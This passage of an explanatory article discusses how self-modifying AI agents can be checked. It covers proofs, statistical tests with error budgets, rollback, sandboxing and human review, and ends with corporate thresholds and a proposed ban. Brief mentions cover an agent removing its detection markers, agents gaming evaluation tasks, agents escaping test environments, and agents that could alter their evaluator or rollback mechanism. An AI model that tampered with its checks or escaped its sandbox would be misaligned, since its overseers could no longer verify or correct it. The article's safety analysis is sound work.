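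No language-model agent has a guarantee this strong. But the guarantee depends on axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the possible environments and the reward. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the proof gives little assurance about the real one. If the reward is badly chosen, the machine will reliably pursue the wrong goal. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. The machine also has to pass up any improvement it can't prove useful because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time.

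### Why better theorem provers are not enough

AI now proves hard theorems, so finding a proof is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2003. The larger obstacle is stating precisely what to prove. To make "This editing tool will make the agent more useful" as exact as a conjecture in number theory, someone would have to specify how the model responds in every context where the tool might appear, and which repositories, websites and customers the agent will encounter.

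Anyone who has the model's weights can find out what it computes for a given input by running it, but the value of an edit depends on all the inputs still to come. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the example of a testing tool that suits one set-up and confuses the agent in another. They therefore replaced proofs with benchmark tests.

Adding probabilities doesn't remove this obstacle. Schmidhuber's machine can reason about an uncertain environment, but somebody still has to supply axioms about which environments are possible. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also see the practical difficulty as obtaining the model and the proof, rather than any conflict between logic and probability.

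Proof is more practical for narrow claims about code. An agent might prove that a faster date parser always returns the same result as the old one, or that its control program never calls the payment tool without an approval code. Neither proof would show that the agent does better work, but the second would hold no matter what text the model produced. Written instructions can't guarantee this. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that plain-text security rules are easy to bypass over long tasks, and lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research direction.

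### How useless edits pass tests

Most self-modifying agents rely on tests to check their edits. The agent studies its failures on one set of tasks and proposes an edit, then a separate program scores the edited agent on both that set and a held-out set. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts an edit only if the score rises on at least one of the two sets and falls on neither.

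Held-out tasks give less protection against luck than against memorised answers, particularly when one edit after another faces the same tasks. Suppose a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing. Out of 100 useless edits, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes, if the tests are independent, is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Useless edits still pass even when some of the proposals are good. Say 10 of the 100 edits help and the test detects eight of them. Four or five of the other 90 will also pass, so a third or more of the accepted edits do nothing. A harmful edit is less likely to pass than a useless one, but even a useless edit adds code, which may do damage that the test doesn't cover.

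### An error budget for the whole run

One remedy is to make each test stricter. If each of 100 tests lets a useless edit through only 0.05% of the time, the chance of accepting any useless edit is at most 5%. When nobody knows how many edits there will be, the allowance can shrink as the run goes on. With a total budget $\delta$, test number $k$ gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

For a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts.

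The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues uses a budget of this kind:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development tasks.
2. It freezes the chosen version and reserves an allowance before it sees any new results.
3. It compares the old and new versions on freshly drawn tasks.
4. It installs the new version only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance. Failed and interrupted tests also use up budget, so a restart doesn't bring a new one.

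Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement stays within the budget, even when each proposal depends on earlier results. The proof assumes that each test has the error rate it is supposed to have, and that the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the access to fresh data or the record of the budget. The guarantee does not cover changes to any of those three.

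The guarantee covers only the average score on one chosen measure, so it does not limit rare disasters. If an edit causes one serious accident in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks will show no accident 95% of the time.

Small gains are also expensive to confirm. Wu and colleagues give a number of tasks that is always enough for one simple test:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

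Here $\mu$ is the true gain, $\alpha$ is the allowance and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real improvement. With $\beta$ at 20%, the formula gives roughly these numbers:

| Test | Allowance | Tasks for a 10-point gain | Tasks for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, no budget | 5% | 1,800 | 45,000 |
| Tenth test in a budget | 0.045% | 3,300 | 82,000 |
| Hundredth test in a budget | 0.0005% | 4,500 | 113,000 |

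More efficient tests need fewer tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. An agent can draw from those 500 repeatedly, but the result then applies only to them and not to programming in general. The budget adds fairly little to the number of tasks needed, since the hundredth test takes only 2.5 times as many as an ordinary one. The size of the gain matters much more, because confirming a two-point gain takes 25 times as many tasks as confirming a ten-point gain.

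The experiments suggest that testing on fresh data matters more than having a budget. In one, a program had 40 chances to adjust the settings of a numerical method. When it adopted every change that looked good in eight trial comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, none of the 2,000 runs accepted such a change, but they used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on fresh data also let through no unhelpful changes, and it used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

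In simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.35% and 3.95% to 0.20% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the stricter tests also rejected more useful changes. When Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier, it accepted one change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points and rejected another that had gained 0.4 points in development but nothing on fresh draws. None of these experiments used a language-model agent.

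Wu and colleagues also show that a system with a lifetime budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a fixed cap on how much evidence each test can supply. To keep improving forever, an agent would need increasingly informative tests or would have to give up the lifetime guarantee.

### Repairs that break something else

Agents usually write an edit to fix a failure, and the edit may break something that used to work. Cai and colleagues work out how much breakage is tolerable. Let $Z$ be the share of attempts that fail, $\lambda$ the smallest contribution that the edit makes to the overall score by fixing failures, and $\delta$ (no longer the error budget) the largest average change in the score on work that used to succeed. The edit is sure to help overall if

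$$\lambda > (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose an agent fails on 40% of its tasks, and an edit adds five points to its overall score by fixing failures. If scores on the other 60% change by at most five points on average, the possible loss is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the edit gains at least two points overall. If those scores might change by ten points, the possible loss is six points, more than the five gained, and the edit isn't safe to accept on this evidence.

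The rule gets harder to satisfy as the agent improves. An agent that fails 5% of the time can gain at most five points. With the same five-point limit on changes elsewhere, it could lose 4.75 points, leaving 0.25 points to cover all measurement error. Further improvement may be possible, but this rule can't confirm it. Cai and colleagues therefore propose measuring what each edit actually loses instead of assuming the worst. This raises the level up to which improvement can be confirmed, although the remaining gains become smaller and can be harder to verify.

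### Undoing changes that did not pay off

An agent can also make a change first and judge it later. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, developed a method for this long before language-model agents. Before each change, the learner saves what it needs to restore its old behaviour. From time to time it checks whether its average reward since each surviving change is higher than its average since the change before. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to now and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the times of the surviving changes, it requires

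$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

If the latest change fails this condition, the learner undoes it and checks the one before.

For example, a learner has earned 100 points in 100 hours. It made one change at hour 40, when it had 30 points, and another at hour 70, when it had 70. Its lifetime average is 1.0 points an hour. Since the first change it has averaged 70/60, or about 1.17, and since the second 30/30, or 1.0. The second change fails because 1.0 is less than 1.17, so the learner undoes it and keeps the first.

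Time spent on learning counts against a change, which discourages time-consuming changes that bring little. A change also gets credit for later gains that it made possible, which a test run immediately afterwards might miss. But the learner has only one history to judge from. If the tasks happen to get harder after hour 70, the learner will undo a good change. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this and assume only that what has worked so far is worth trying again. The method guarantees neither steady progress nor the best possible behaviour, and the learner can respond to harm only after it has happened.

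Current agents have simpler ways to reverse changes. Besides archives like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, ordinary version-control software can restore any saved state of a program. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, which lets agents such as OpenClaw rewrite their source code while in everyday use. MOSS installs a new version only after the user approves it, and restores the old one if the new one fails its health checks.

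### What a rollback cannot restore

Text and code are easier to roll back than weights because, as in the billing example, a programmer can usually remove one bad note or edit and keep the good ones that came after it.

Actions in the outside world are harder to undo than any of these. Suppose a bad edit makes an agent pay the wrong supplier in 1% of cases, and the agent makes 200 payments a day. If the company notices after ten days, restoring the old code may take a minute, but about 20 wrong payments will already have gone out. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the effects it was designed to recover from, and calls for authorisation and spending limits on consequential actions. It also recommends keeping an agent's capabilities separate from its permissions. An agent that writes itself a payment tool shouldn't automatically get permission to make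 payments.

### Safeguards in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

In both experiments, the agent had no control over the model, the tests or (except in one side experiment with Hyperagents) the choice of parents. The experiments also ran its code in isolation and recorded what it did.

| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Sandbox with limited network access and strict time limits | Containers with no general network access and limits on time, memory and computing |
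| Logged | Code changes and evaluations for each agent | Prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluations |

Neither setup guarantees that the agent it produces is safe to use. Isolation limits what an agent can damage during the experiment. Logs help people find out afterwards what went wrong, as they did when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its detection markers. Zhang and colleagues did not use the resulting agents in real development work. *Hyperagents* also withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledges that an agent could still game the tasks used during the search.

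Isolation can fail too. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed cases of agents getting out of their test environments.

*Hyperagents* keeps the evaluation and the choice of parent agents fixed, which it says makes experiments safer and more stable. It also counts this as a limitation and suggests letting future agents modify both, which would remove a condition that the statistical guarantees depend on. Zhang and colleagues mention the opposite approach for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is to include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

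### When changes come faster than people can review them

*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. Its experiments don't demonstrate this, and the Darwin Gödel Machine was slow enough to follow, making 80 edits in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. If each edit takes half an hour to read, one person could review a day's edits in three hours, but 100 edits a day would take 50 hours.

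Automatic tests can reduce reviewers' workload by rejecting most edits before anyone reads them. Reviewers can also concentrate on edits that affect permissions, network access, the evaluator or the rollback mechanism, where a mistake could disable the other checks. Even with plenty of time, they could miss a harmless-looking change like AFlow's, so they need safety test results alongside the code. They also need the authority to reject a change even if it raises the score.

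### Company thresholds and a proposed ban

Some developers have rules for when AI greatly speeds up AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This level requires stronger security. The "Critical" level covers fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

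The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a similar threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Companies revise these documents, so the thresholds may have changed since then.

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is well below fivefold, though the estimate uses a different baseline. These thresholds apply to a whole company's research, so they wouldn't stop a small agent from rewriting its scaffold. Each company also has to judge its own models while its competitors keep advancing.

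A law could apply to all US companies at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason reported that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The main argument for such a ban is that if a system began improving itself faster than people could check it, there might be no time left to write a law. A common rule would also keep cautious companies from losing ground to reckless ones, at least within the United States. But companies in other countries could carry on, and Americans would lose some of the benefits of faster research, including research on safety.

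Defining the banned activity would be difficult. Reason objects in a headline that the September bill "would criminalize today's AI", and a loosely worded ban on recursive self-improvement could do the same, because AI already writes much of the code that AI companies use to build new models. A broad definition might also cover Hyperagents, or a hobbyist's agent that edits its own prompts. A ban on scaffold changes would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a scaffold can be a hundred lines of text on a laptop. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that a regulator can find and inspect, so a ban limited to models that train their successors without human approval would be much easier to enforce.
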